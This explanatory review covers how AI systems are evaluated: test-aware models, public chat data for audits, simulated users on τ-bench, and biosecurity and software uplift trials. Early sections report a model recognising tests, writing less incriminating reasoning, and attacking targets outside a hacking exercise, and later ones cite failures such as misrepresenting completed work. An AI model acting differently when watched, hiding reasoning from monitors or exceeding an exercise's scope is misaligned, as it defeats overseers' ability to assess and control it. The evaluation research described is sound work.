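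Astra's advantage remained when OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model had shown awareness of being tested. Excluding those tasks helps only if the models write down their suspicions, and the same system card reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. For chatbots in early 2026, using the openings of real conversations nearly eliminated the signs of a test. This seems to help less with a newer model working as an agent, perhaps because so much of its environment has to be invented.

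Outside evaluators had more trouble. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra expressed awareness of being in a test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. The UK's AI Security Institute found that in simulated hacking challenges, Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the exercise, such as open-source software projects. This bad result might not be real, because Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and the institute could not yet tell how much this affected its behaviour.

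### Auditing without the private records

Only OpenAI can replay recent ChatGPT conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested whether outsiders could instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT in return for agreeing to the release of their anonymised chats. Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, had five of OpenAI's models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the replies' failure rates in 19 categories with those in private records.

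The old conversations did better than one might expect. For kinds of misalignment such as deception, the average error was a factor of 3.6. It rose only to 4.0 when the grader couldn't see the model's reasoning, which outsiders usually can't. Williams and colleagues, who used three of the models and included harmful content, put WildChat's average error at 2.44, against 1.75 for recent private records. In their tests, WildChat was correct 63.9% of the time in predicting which of two models would do better, where guessing would give 50%. WildChat can therefore show roughly which failures are common, but it is a weak guide for choosing between similar models.

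WildChat did worse in six categories tied to agentic work, such as misrepresenting completed work and lying about tools, where Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger than in the remaining categories. (They cannot have averaged these errors the same way as the 3.6, because six of the eight misalignment categories behind that figure are the agentic ones.) About two thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. People in 2023 were not asking chatbots to do hours of software work, so WildChat has almost no conversations of that kind to replay.

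The public substitute is therefore weakest for the systems that can do the most damage. An outside auditor of a coding agent has to accept the developer's figures, negotiate access or invent scenarios that the model may recognise as tests. Even when a developer grants access, it can be brief. Apollo had three days with Astra and could read its chain of thought for only two of them.

Sheahan and Carroll propose that developers check open, consented collections against their private data, as they did with WildChat, and that somebody build newer ones that include long tasks and tool use. The first would let an auditor know how far to trust a public collection without seeing anyone's private conversations, but the developer would still control the check. WildChat consists of ChatGPT conversations, and nobody has shown that it predicts the behaviour of other companies' models equally well.

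### A synthetic audit that agreed

Some evidence suggests that real conversations may matter less than all this implies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any reply it considered misaligned. They compared the resulting ranking with published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that involves no real users and instead generates long conversations designed to draw out deception, resistance to oversight and other dangerous behaviour. For the 11 models in both sets, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.973 and put 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order.

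Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement, without choosing between them. WildChat may pick up a general tendency to behave safely that carries over to the high-stakes situations Petri was built for. Or Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary faults, such as making things up or complying too readily, in which case we would learn little from either method about rare and dangerous behaviour. Both sets of scores also follow a similar trend over time, so the models' release dates alone could explain some of the agreement.

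The judge may also have introduced bias, since it was an OpenAI model grading OpenAI models. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the exercise with o3 as the judge, and the order hardly changed. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this rules out a quirk of one judge but not a preference that both share.

Even taken at face value, the agreement is only about how models rank. Invented conversations may be enough for a customer who only wants to know which of two models behaves better overall. But a developer who has to decide whether a failure will affect ten users a day or ten thousand needs to know how often it happens in real use, which a Petri score doesn't estimate.

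### Failures that users do not notice

People may also be less necessary for reading the records than for producing them. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had AI judges search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that a user's mood was getting worse, then work out whether the model had done something to cause it. These conversations were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour. Users appeared unable to notice some of the failures the judges found.

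In one conversation, a distressed user asked for help with messages begging another person for money. The model first advised against asking, but then wrote a polished request for a gift card. The judge recognised a pattern common in romance scams. The user had no reason to complain, and the person who might have lost money was not in the conversation.

Other failures depended on what the user did next. One user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, but the request could have meant either a few cells or whole rows. The model didn't ask which the user meant or suggest a backup, and wrote code that deleted whole rows. The user ran it, then reported that all their data was gone. Sheahan notes that the mistake would have been hard to detect without that message.

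More capable judges gave severity ratings closer to those of human experts, and they found more of the real problems while avoiding false alarms. They still have blind spots, and so does this search, because it starts from users whose mood gets worse. The people who tried the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025 mostly seemed to like it, so the search might never have flagged their conversations for review.

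## Can simulated users replace people in tests of AI agents?

Replaying real conversations tests only a model's next reply, but many of the tasks people give AI agents take a longer exchange. For example, a customer changing a flight might look up her booking number when the agent asks for it, turn down the first offer and change her mind halfway through. To test agents on such tasks, evaluators usually use a user simulator, a language model told to act as the user. Simulators are cheap and can hold thousands of conversations at once, but they can only guess what a real customer would say next.

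### How τ-bench works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of this kind, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In one retail task, the simulator receives a hidden instruction to play Yusuf Rossi, who wants to exchange a keyboard he bought for one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no clicky keyboard that is also full-size and backlit, he would rather exchange only the thermostat.

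The agent sees none of this. It has the shop's written policy and tools for searching and changing a database of customers, orders and products. It has to find out what Yusuf wants by talking to him, check what is available and make the exchange. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the database matches the state that the correct actions would have produced, and whether the agent's messages include any facts the customer needed. The agent passes only if both checks succeed.

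Yao and colleagues also proposed a reliability measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time would succeed in all of four attempts only 41% of the time. The customer's wording changes between attempts, so a simulator that varies it too little could make an agent look more reliable than it is.

The final check is easy to run and repeat, but people wrote the answer key and made mistakes. *Benchmark*, a page on a Princeton University website, reports known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including incorrect answers and ambiguous descriptions. systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench* describes two successors, τ²-bench (2025) and τ³-bench (March 2026). Both studies that had people play the customer used the original tasks.

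### The same tasks with 451 people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people in the United States play the customers. Each person read a task instruction, talked to an agent running on GPT-5.2 and then rated it in a survey. Three separate groups covered all 165 tasks, which let the researchers measure how much people differ. Then 31 language models played the same customers with the same agent.

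The researchers scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on a User-Sim Index, the average of six parts. Four parts describe behaviour: communication style, how the user gives information, how the user asks for clarification, and how the user reacts to errors. Each of these averages several simple counts, such as the share of messages containing a polite word. If a count is M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

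100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

which equals 100 when the two match. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, so it would score 48 on that count. The fifth part compares how often the agent succeeds with the simulator and with people on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth compares their ratings of the agent.

People scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. These scores are hard to interpret because they average six very different measures, and the individual scores are more informative. DeepSeek-V3.1 came close to people in its reactions to errors (87.6, against 93.5) but was far from them in communication style (45.1, against 87.4).

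The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most helpful ones. Differences in how people and simulators behaved in the transcripts may explain the gap. In a task about returning an air purifier, the person playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" when asked for a name and postcode, gave further details only when prompted, and took eight turns. GPT-4o, simulating the same customer, wrote in full sentences and finished in three turns. In another task, the agent had found the wrong reservation, and the person replied "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o apologised for not knowing the right one and asked the agent to add three bags to the one it had found.

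An agent that meets only such customers gets little practice with vague requests or impatience. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode". The explanation is plausible, but they did not change one trait at a time to see which raised the success rate.

They tried to make a simulator less agreeable by telling GPT-5-mini, on 50 tasks, to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. The share of its messages that were polite fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did, used even more dashes than before, and showed less emotion. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

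People also disagreed with the database check. They judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the check marked as failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as passed. Faulty answer keys may explain some of this, but customers can also be wrong, for instance when a friendly agent has exchanged the wrong item. The database is better evidence of what the agent did, though the survey is more useful for assessing customers' experience. Simulated users were poor substitutes for people in the survey. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-point scale.

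### Errors in both directions

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups. GPT-4o was both the agent and the simulated customer. To grade retail tasks by difficulty, they ran each one five times with the simulator. They then chose 18 tasks, three at each of the six possible success rates from 0% to 100%.

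On the tasks that the agent always failed with the simulator, it succeeded in 30.8% of conversations with Americans. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with Americans. The average gap across difficulty levels, which the researchers call the calibration error, was 15.1 percentage points.

Part of this pattern follows from the design. No success rate can fall below 0%, so the simulator could only underestimate the agent on the hardest tasks. Five runs are also very few, since an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail all five about a third of the time. The shortfall on the middling tasks is harder to explain this way, because more runs with the simulator would probably have moved that 60% towards the retail average of 68%, not down to 39%.

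The simulator also fitted some groups worse than others. These are the results for participants aged 18 to 34:

| Group | Calibration error (points) | Agent's success with people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2 |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5 |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7 |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0 |

Among Americans of all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap was widest among people over 55, at 52.1% and 33.4%. The gap remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI, while the differences between countries were not significant. All the Standard American English speakers were white and all the African American Vernacular English speakers were Black,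 so the study can't separate dialect from other differences between the groups. The significance tests cover only success rates, so the evidence that the agent serves some Americans worse is stronger than the evidence that the simulator represents them worse.

Seshadri and colleagues then read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with the simulator to see who was at fault. The user alone caused 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with the simulator, while the agent alone caused 24.5% and 48.9%, respectively. A developer who reads only simulated failures would see too many of the agent's own errors and too few misunderstandings.

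However, some of the human errors may come from the role-play. Participants in both studies were following someone else's shopping list, and a real customer is less likely to forget which thermostat she wants. Medical training has a similar problem. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compares AI-generated patients with human actors because privacy makes real patients' conversations hard to obtain. The actors are also imitating patients, so an AI patient that matched them perfectly might still be unlike a real one.

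### How far the two studies agree

Both studies found that simulated customers are much too polite and that changing the prompt does not reliably fix this. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulator to limit its politeness, the calibration error fell for Indian, Kenyan and African American participants but rose for Nigerians and for speakers of Standard American English. Both studies also found that agents succeed less often, on average, with people than with simulated customers. The drop was smaller in *Lost in Simulation*, from 50% with simulated customers (a rate fixed by the choice of tasks) to 45.2% with Americans.

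The studies differ on whether simulators always overstate the agent's success. Zhou and colleagues emphasise inflated success, but their calibration measure ignores the direction of each error, so it could not have shown an underestimate of success on hard tasks. Even in their own results, the agent did worse with all four specialised simulators than with people, apparently because those simulators could not follow the instructions well enough.

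An agent's score also depends on which model simulates the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, the same agent succeeded on 67.0% of all retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and on 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. Anyone comparing two agents tested with different simulators could mistake such a gap for a difference in the agents' quality.

One result from Zhou and colleagues favours simulators. At each level of difficulty, the agent's success rates differed by an average of 8.1 points between two groups of people, and by 9.6 points between GPT-4o and people. Chance probably accounts for much of both figures in samples of this size. Still, GPT-4o predicted how often the agent would succeed almost as well as a second group of people did, even though it didn't talk like them.

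### When the user has to ask the question

The user's contribution is easier to see in tests with exam questions than in customer service tests, which also involve policies, tools and databases. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) compared accuracy on 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning for a model alone, people alone, and people after talking to the model.

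A model's score when working alone was a poor guide to how well people scored with its help. In the usual exam format, where the model replies with a single letter, the two scores differed by 21 points on average. The gap fell to 10 points when the model could answer in its own words. GPT-4o beat the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b by 25 points when the models worked alone, but by only 9 points when people used them, or 5 if people had first tried the question themselves.

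People affected how the conversations turned out in ways that a test of the model alone cannot show. They often left out part of the question or the answer options, so the model had less information. They also caught some of the model's mistakes, which helped more with the weaker model because it made more of them.

Chang and colleagues then built a simulator for this task. Fine-tuning it on some of the real conversations raised the correlation between simulated and real accuracy by 0.22 to 0.26 on questions it had not seen. This improvement was possible because the researchers had already collected thousands of conversations with people doing the same task.

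### Whether people would rely on the answer

An assistant's effect also depends on whether people believe it. The Rel-A.I. study showed 50 people the start of an AI's answer, such as "I'm certain it's", and asked whether they would use the answer or look it up themselves. It covered five subjects and three levels of expressed certainty. In October 2026, Wang and Hu repeated the study with language models in place of the people (*Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*).

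The models correctly predicted that confident wording makes people more willing to rely on an answer, but their predictions of how much were wrong. When the AI sounded certain about college mathematics, people relied on it 90.1% of the time, while the best simulator, Mistral Small, relied on it 43.2% of the time. Mistral Small's average error over all 15 conditions was 22.5 points.

A researcher might want to know only whether people trust an AI more on some subjects than on others, not how much they trust it overall. Mistral Small's estimates of these differences were off by 8.3 points on average. Wang and Hu calculate that repeating the study with 50 new people would give an error of about 3.5 points. Assuming that the subject makes no difference, which requires no data, gives an error of 4.6 points, still smaller than the simulator's.

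Adding varied personas to another model, Phi 3.5 mini, cut its error on the overall levels from 37.8 to 20.0 points but raised its error on the differences between subjects from 10.3 to 17.2. The models tested are small or older open models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, and the human data used for comparison come from a single study with no individual records. The result shows how a simulator can fail at this task, but a current frontier model might do better.

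### Simulators trained on real users

Developers train chatbots to be clear, complete and polite, which makes them bad at imitating people who are not. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) therefore trained UserLM-8b to write the user's messages in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, given only a general description of what the user wanted. A GPT-4o assistant's success rate on coding and mathematics problems was 74.6% when GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did.

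An assistant may score lower with a simulated user because the simulator is as vague as a real person or because it leaves out information the assistant needs. A lower score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the simulator is more realistic. UserLM-8b scored 62.0 on the User-Sim Index, below most of the role-playing models, and sometimes opened by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

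Gul, Laban and colleagues tried to fix this with UserLM-2.0, described in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (October 2026). They started with a model trained on real users' messages, then rewarded it for conveying the whole task and for writing messages that a detector classified as coming from a real user. They retrained the detector every 25 steps to tell real users from simulated ones. Without this retraining, the simulator settled on a narrow range of message lengths that passed as real with that detector but with few others.

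A simulated conversation counts as valid if it has no basic faults, ends properly, conveys at least 80% of the task and is classified as human by at least one of three detectors. UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator and 6.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Real conversations passed 80.2% of the time, so UserLM-2.0 closed about half of the gap between the best earlier simulator and real users.

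That estimate is generous. Fooling one detector in three is a lenient standard. A detector trained specifically on UserLM-2.0's output gave the model's conversations an average 9.4% chance of being real, compared with 96.4% for real conversations. On tasks with seven requirements, only 12.6% of the model's conversations were valid. UserLM-2.0 learned only from chatbot conversations without files or tools, so nobody yet knows how well it would imitate someone supervising a coding agent.

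A simulator's realism matters when developers use it to train assistants. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant with different simulators and tested them on writing tasks with 283 people. Training with a role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score in conversations with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people preferred it to the untrained version only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the copy trained with a simulator based on real users' conversations from WildChat 58.1% of the time. Using a larger model as the simulator brought a significant gain only when that model was trained on real users' conversations.

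Even a realistic simulator may imitate only some kinds of people. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) sorted real and simulated conversations into 500 clusters by how the user behaved, then measured how differently the two sets were distributed across the clusters, with 0 meaning no difference. On coding tasks, the difference between two samples of real users was 0.028, while the difference between real users and the closest of 24 simulators, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 0.246. The gap was larger on writing tasks. Combining two simulators with different habits matched real users more closely than either did alone.

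### Uses for a simulator, and the check it needs

Simulators are well suited to finding faults. If an agent refunds the wrong order while talking to a simulated customer, and someone reads the transcript and rules out a mistake by the simulator, we know the agent can make that error. We can't determine from simulation alone how often it would do so with real customers.

A simulated user can also be reliable for ranking search systems but not for predicting what people will type. *AutoSim* (2026) examines a model that plays the user of a conversational search system. The model's judgements of which results were relevant produced rankings of search systems similar to those from human assessors' judgements, with a rank correlation of up to 0.91. But the model wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users, and its queries almost never found the passages that real users' queries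 found.

Simulated users are riskiest in tests where the user's reaction is part of the harm, as when a chatbot encourages a delusion. In *PRISM-X* (2026), simulated users scored 3.41 on a ten-point scale of agreeing with and validating the assistant, while real users scored 1.18. The simulated conversations were also far too alike, especially on emotional wellbeing, where real people varied most. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) chose Claude Sonnet 5 as its simulator after five internal experts rated the realism of six candidates. Such ratings can weed out implausible users, but they don't show whether an AI system would get the same score with real users.

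To establish whether results from simulated users hold for real ones, evaluators have to run some of the same tests with people. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing agents broadly with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard cases. Evaluators should report whether the ranking of agents and the main conclusions stay the same. If they use human conversations to improve the simulator, they need different conversations to test it. *Lost in Simulation* suggests that participants should also include the groups who will use the system, since results from one group may not apply to another. Trying several simulators first is a cheap way to catch an agent that has adapted to only one of them.

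The number of conversations with people needed to check a simulator depends on how small a difference evaluators want to detect. To distinguish a success rate of 64% from one of 78%, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, they need about 160 independent conversations in each group being compared. To distinguish 65% from 70%, they need nearly 1,400 in each. A few hundred conversations with people can therefore show that a simulator badly overstates an agent's success rate, but they cannot confirm that it ranks two closely matched agents correctly.

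## What do trials with human participants show that benchmarks miss?

In the τ-bench studies, people played customers so that researchers could score an AI agent. In an uplift study, researchers instead compare what people achieve with and without access to an AI system, and the difference is the uplift.

The design comes from medicine. Researchers randomly assign participants to a group that can use the AI system or a control group that can't. If participants chose their own group, the most motivated might all choose the AI system, and researchers couldn't separate its effect from the effect of motivation. Researchers also choose an endpoint in advance, the outcome that counts as success, so that they can't pick whichever result looks best afterwards. If 40% of the AI group and 30% of the control group reach the endpoint, the uplift is 10 percentage points.

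A benchmark score measures how often a model answers a fixed set of questions correctly, so it gives neither percentage. People might do just as well with a search engine, or never think to ask the model the right question. ChatBench found a gap between models' own scores and those of people using them, even on exam questions. The gap could be wider for work that people do with their hands, because they still have to carry out the task after getting a correct answer.

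### The Active Site trial

Governments and AI developers worry that a chatbot could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a post for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The post's author then helped another nonprofit, Active Site, to test whether such models helped novices in a real laboratory.

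Earlier laboratory studies had been short, very small or both. One was a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory that compared employees who had an AI model with others who had only the internet. None of the participants had worked in a biology laboratory before, and one purpose of the pilot was to learn how to run such a study.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the much larger Active Site trial, which had 153 participants from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to a control group with the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous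 requests.

Over eight weeks, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals and a stocked laboratory, but no protocols. The endpoint was completing the three core tasks.

The participants knew whether they had a chatbot, but the staff who judged their work did not. Two couriers collected the samples under code names and mixed the two groups' samples together. The researchers lowered the threshold for success on one core task after the trial had ended, but before they knew who was in which group. Lowering it after they knew would have been a serious flaw.

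Only 4 of the 77 people with AI models completed the core workflow (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut success by three quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With so few successes, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%, a trial would need about 430 people in each group, more than five times as many as this one had.

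The models did seem to help with single steps. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group (p = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. However, someone who gets stuck early also misses every later step, so the 22 comparisons are not independent and the result is weaker evidence than it appears.

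After the main results proved too sparse, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It estimated that AI access made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore makes a very large benefit from the mid-2025 models unlikely, but it can't distinguish a modest benefit from none.

### What the experts had predicted

While the trial was under way, Active Site asked the Forecasting Research Institute to collect predictions of its results. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report on 77 forecasters: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

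| | Success without AI (%) | Success with AI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all forecasters | 12 | 27 |
| Median virologist | 30 | 40 |
| Median superforecaster | 8 | 16 |
| Result | 6.6 | 5.2 |

The virologists know far more about this work than the superforecasters, but their predictions were further off, perhaps because they have forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, so a larger study might rank them differently. The more important result is that the typical forecaster in every group expected AI to help novices finish. Nearly all the errors were in the same direction, so averaging more opinions of this kind would not have corrected them.

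The trial's results changed the forecasters' views slightly. Parry and colleagues had also asked them for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did a trillion dollars of damage. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the control group succeeded, the forecasters put the risk at 0.7%.

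### Large gains on a computer

A study done entirely on computers found a very different result. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI.

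The study had only 57 participants. Ten of them, from fields such as English and philosophy, did all the written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating between the two conditions in a fixed order. But the effect is too large for the design to explain easily. The models often scored higher on their own than the novices using them did, so adding a novice often lowered the score.

Both studies tested novices and used many of the same models. They differed most in what they measured. Zhang and colleagues counted correct answers to benchmark questions, which the models were already good at answering, while Active Site counted physical samples that passed a laboratory test. A trial in which people answer benchmark questions doesn't by itself show what the benchmark misses.

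The model's generation also matters. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites an OpenAI evaluation in which GPT-4 gave 100 participants at most a mild, non-significant advantage over the internet. It also cites an exercise by the research organisation RAND, which found no significant difference in viability between attack plans written with and without AI. These studies also required no hands-on work with equipment, so doing a task on a computer does not guarantee a large gain.

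### Clumsy hands or bad advice

One explanation for the trial's result is tacit knowledge, which people pick up by practice and can't easily get from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The AI group's confidence in the models fell between the second and eighth weeks, while the control group grew more confident that a model would have helped them.

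*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) identified a second cause from the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. It examined how participants chose materials and a method for one of the core tasks, a step they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded at the task, so the difficulty seemed to lie in the laboratory work.

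However, many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had both the right materials and a suitable method in their final attempt. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the hands-on part was 41%, about twice what the original figures implied. More than half of the people who had chosen correctly still failed for lack of laboratory skill, but bad advice from the models had already stopped many others.

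This matters for predicting what newer models will do, because developers can correct a model's bad advice more easily than they can get it to teach someone to use a pipette by chat. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and answer badly written questions better. They expect that future trials could find more uplift. This is reasonable, but it rests on a test of the models' answers, and novices may make new mistakes even with better answers.

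### How far the result reaches

Participants may also have been slow to learn how to use the models. They had four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong with an experiment. However, people who used the models more did no better at cell culture. This is weak counterevidence, because people may turn to a chatbot most when they are stuck, which would hide any benefit. A determined attacker could have months to practise and might build tools around the model, but would also have to obtain a laboratory and materials, which Active Site supplied to participants.

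The trial also provides little evidence about experts, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a more precise question. The co-author writing for METR considers trials with expert teams essential, but warns that they will be much harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit than students, and there is no ready-made measure of success for research that nobody has done before.

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. After seeing the first results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. These forecasts are a poor substitute for repeating the trial, because the forecasters' first predictions were so wrong. Benchmark makers are meanwhile trying to get closer to laboratory conditions. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces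 100 tasks built on raw experimental data, because charts chosen for scientific papers may leave out the ambiguity of everyday work. Such tasks can show whether a model interprets messy results correctly, but not whether a novice would have obtained usable results from the experiment.

### Developers who would not work without AI

An uplift study needs people willing to do without the AI system, and they are becoming harder to find. METR discovered this when it repeated an experiment on software developers. In the first version, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do in their own projects. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

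METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together contributed more than 800 tasks. The original developers now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less (METR, 2026), but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved.

The main reason is that more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the experiment lost the people who expected AI to help them most. METR probably made this worse by cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

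The developers who took part also chose which tasks to submit. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held some back because they did not want to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take 5 hours each with or without AI, and the other two take 20 hours each without it and 2 hours each with it. AI cuts the total from 80 hours to 44. But if the developer withholds the two tasks he would hate to do without AI, the experiment will show no saving. Random assignment doesn't help, because it applies only to tasks the researchers know about.

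Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. The time records became harder to trust because developers often worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

Each remedy has a drawback. METR could run a shorter, more intensive study, but it would have to pay more. It could set the tasks itself, which would stop developers from withholding them, but the study would no longer measure the work they would otherwise have done. It could also assign each developer to work either always or never with AI. Developers would then have less reason to withhold tasks, but even fewer AI enthusiasts would sign up, and the study would need more people to detect the same effect.

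Researchers can also use internal company records, which need no control group but make cause and effect harder to establish. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions a heavily redacted METR study, published in November 2026, suggesting that AI may be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. The slowdown of early 2025 therefore seems specific to the tools of that time.

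This problem affects laboratory trials less because researchers can block AI on the computers they provide. Only 4 of the 76 people in Active Site's control group reported using AI occasionally to help with the study. But it will probably get harder each year to find students who will go eight weeks without AI.

### Timing people to measure machines

Human participants also supply the scale for one of the most cited measures of AI progress, METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the longer a task took the experts, the less likely a model was to succeed. In the usual form of the analysis, the chance that a model completes a task that takes a person time t is

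p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. If h is 12 hours and β is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 3 hours.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long people took to do them, so a model with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task in minutes. The human times let readers understand how hard the tasks are, while a 60% success rate alone would mean little to anyone who hadn't seen them.

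These human baselines are less solid than they look on a graph. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says the times are probably too long, because the people tested know less about each task than a professional doing similar work in their own job. Where METR has no reliable measurement, it uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks. By January 2026 the set contained 228 tasks, but only 31 took eight hours or more (METR, 2026).

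Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that METR, where she works, has to guess human completion times more often for long tasks than for short ones. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 had also reached the top of Anthropic's own tests for automating research, so the company asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could do the work of an entry-level colleague, and they said no.

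Errors in the human completion times affect METR's estimates of models' time horizons more than its estimate of how fast those horizons grow. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) points out that METR averages only the successful human attempts, which makes a task look easier than it is if many people failed it. Accounting for the failures raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's timed experts were systematically faster or slower than typical experts, by as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. But the time it takes for horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all the models alike doesn't change the growth rate. The doubling time could be less reliable if METR used stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could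 not test.

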